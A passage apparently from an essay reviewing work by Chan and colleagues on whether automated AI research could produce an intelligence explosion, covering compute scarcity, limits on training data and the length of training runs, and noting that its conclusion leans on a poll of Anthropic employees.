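Even the low figure is hundreds of times the research staff of any AI company. But if computing power for experiments is already scarce with a few thousand researchers, millions more would mostly lengthen the wait for it, unless they were much better at choosing experiments or at learning from small ones.

Chan and colleagues leave this and several other questions open. They have no data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest. Public text from the internet may grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028, and nobody knows how far model-generated text can replace it. The largest training runs take three months or more, although companies can keep improving a finished model in the meantime.

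They conclude that productivity gains from AI are still below the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. They take this conclusion from Cunningham and colleagues, whose estimate depends on the poll of 130 Anthropic employees, so it isn't independent confirmation.
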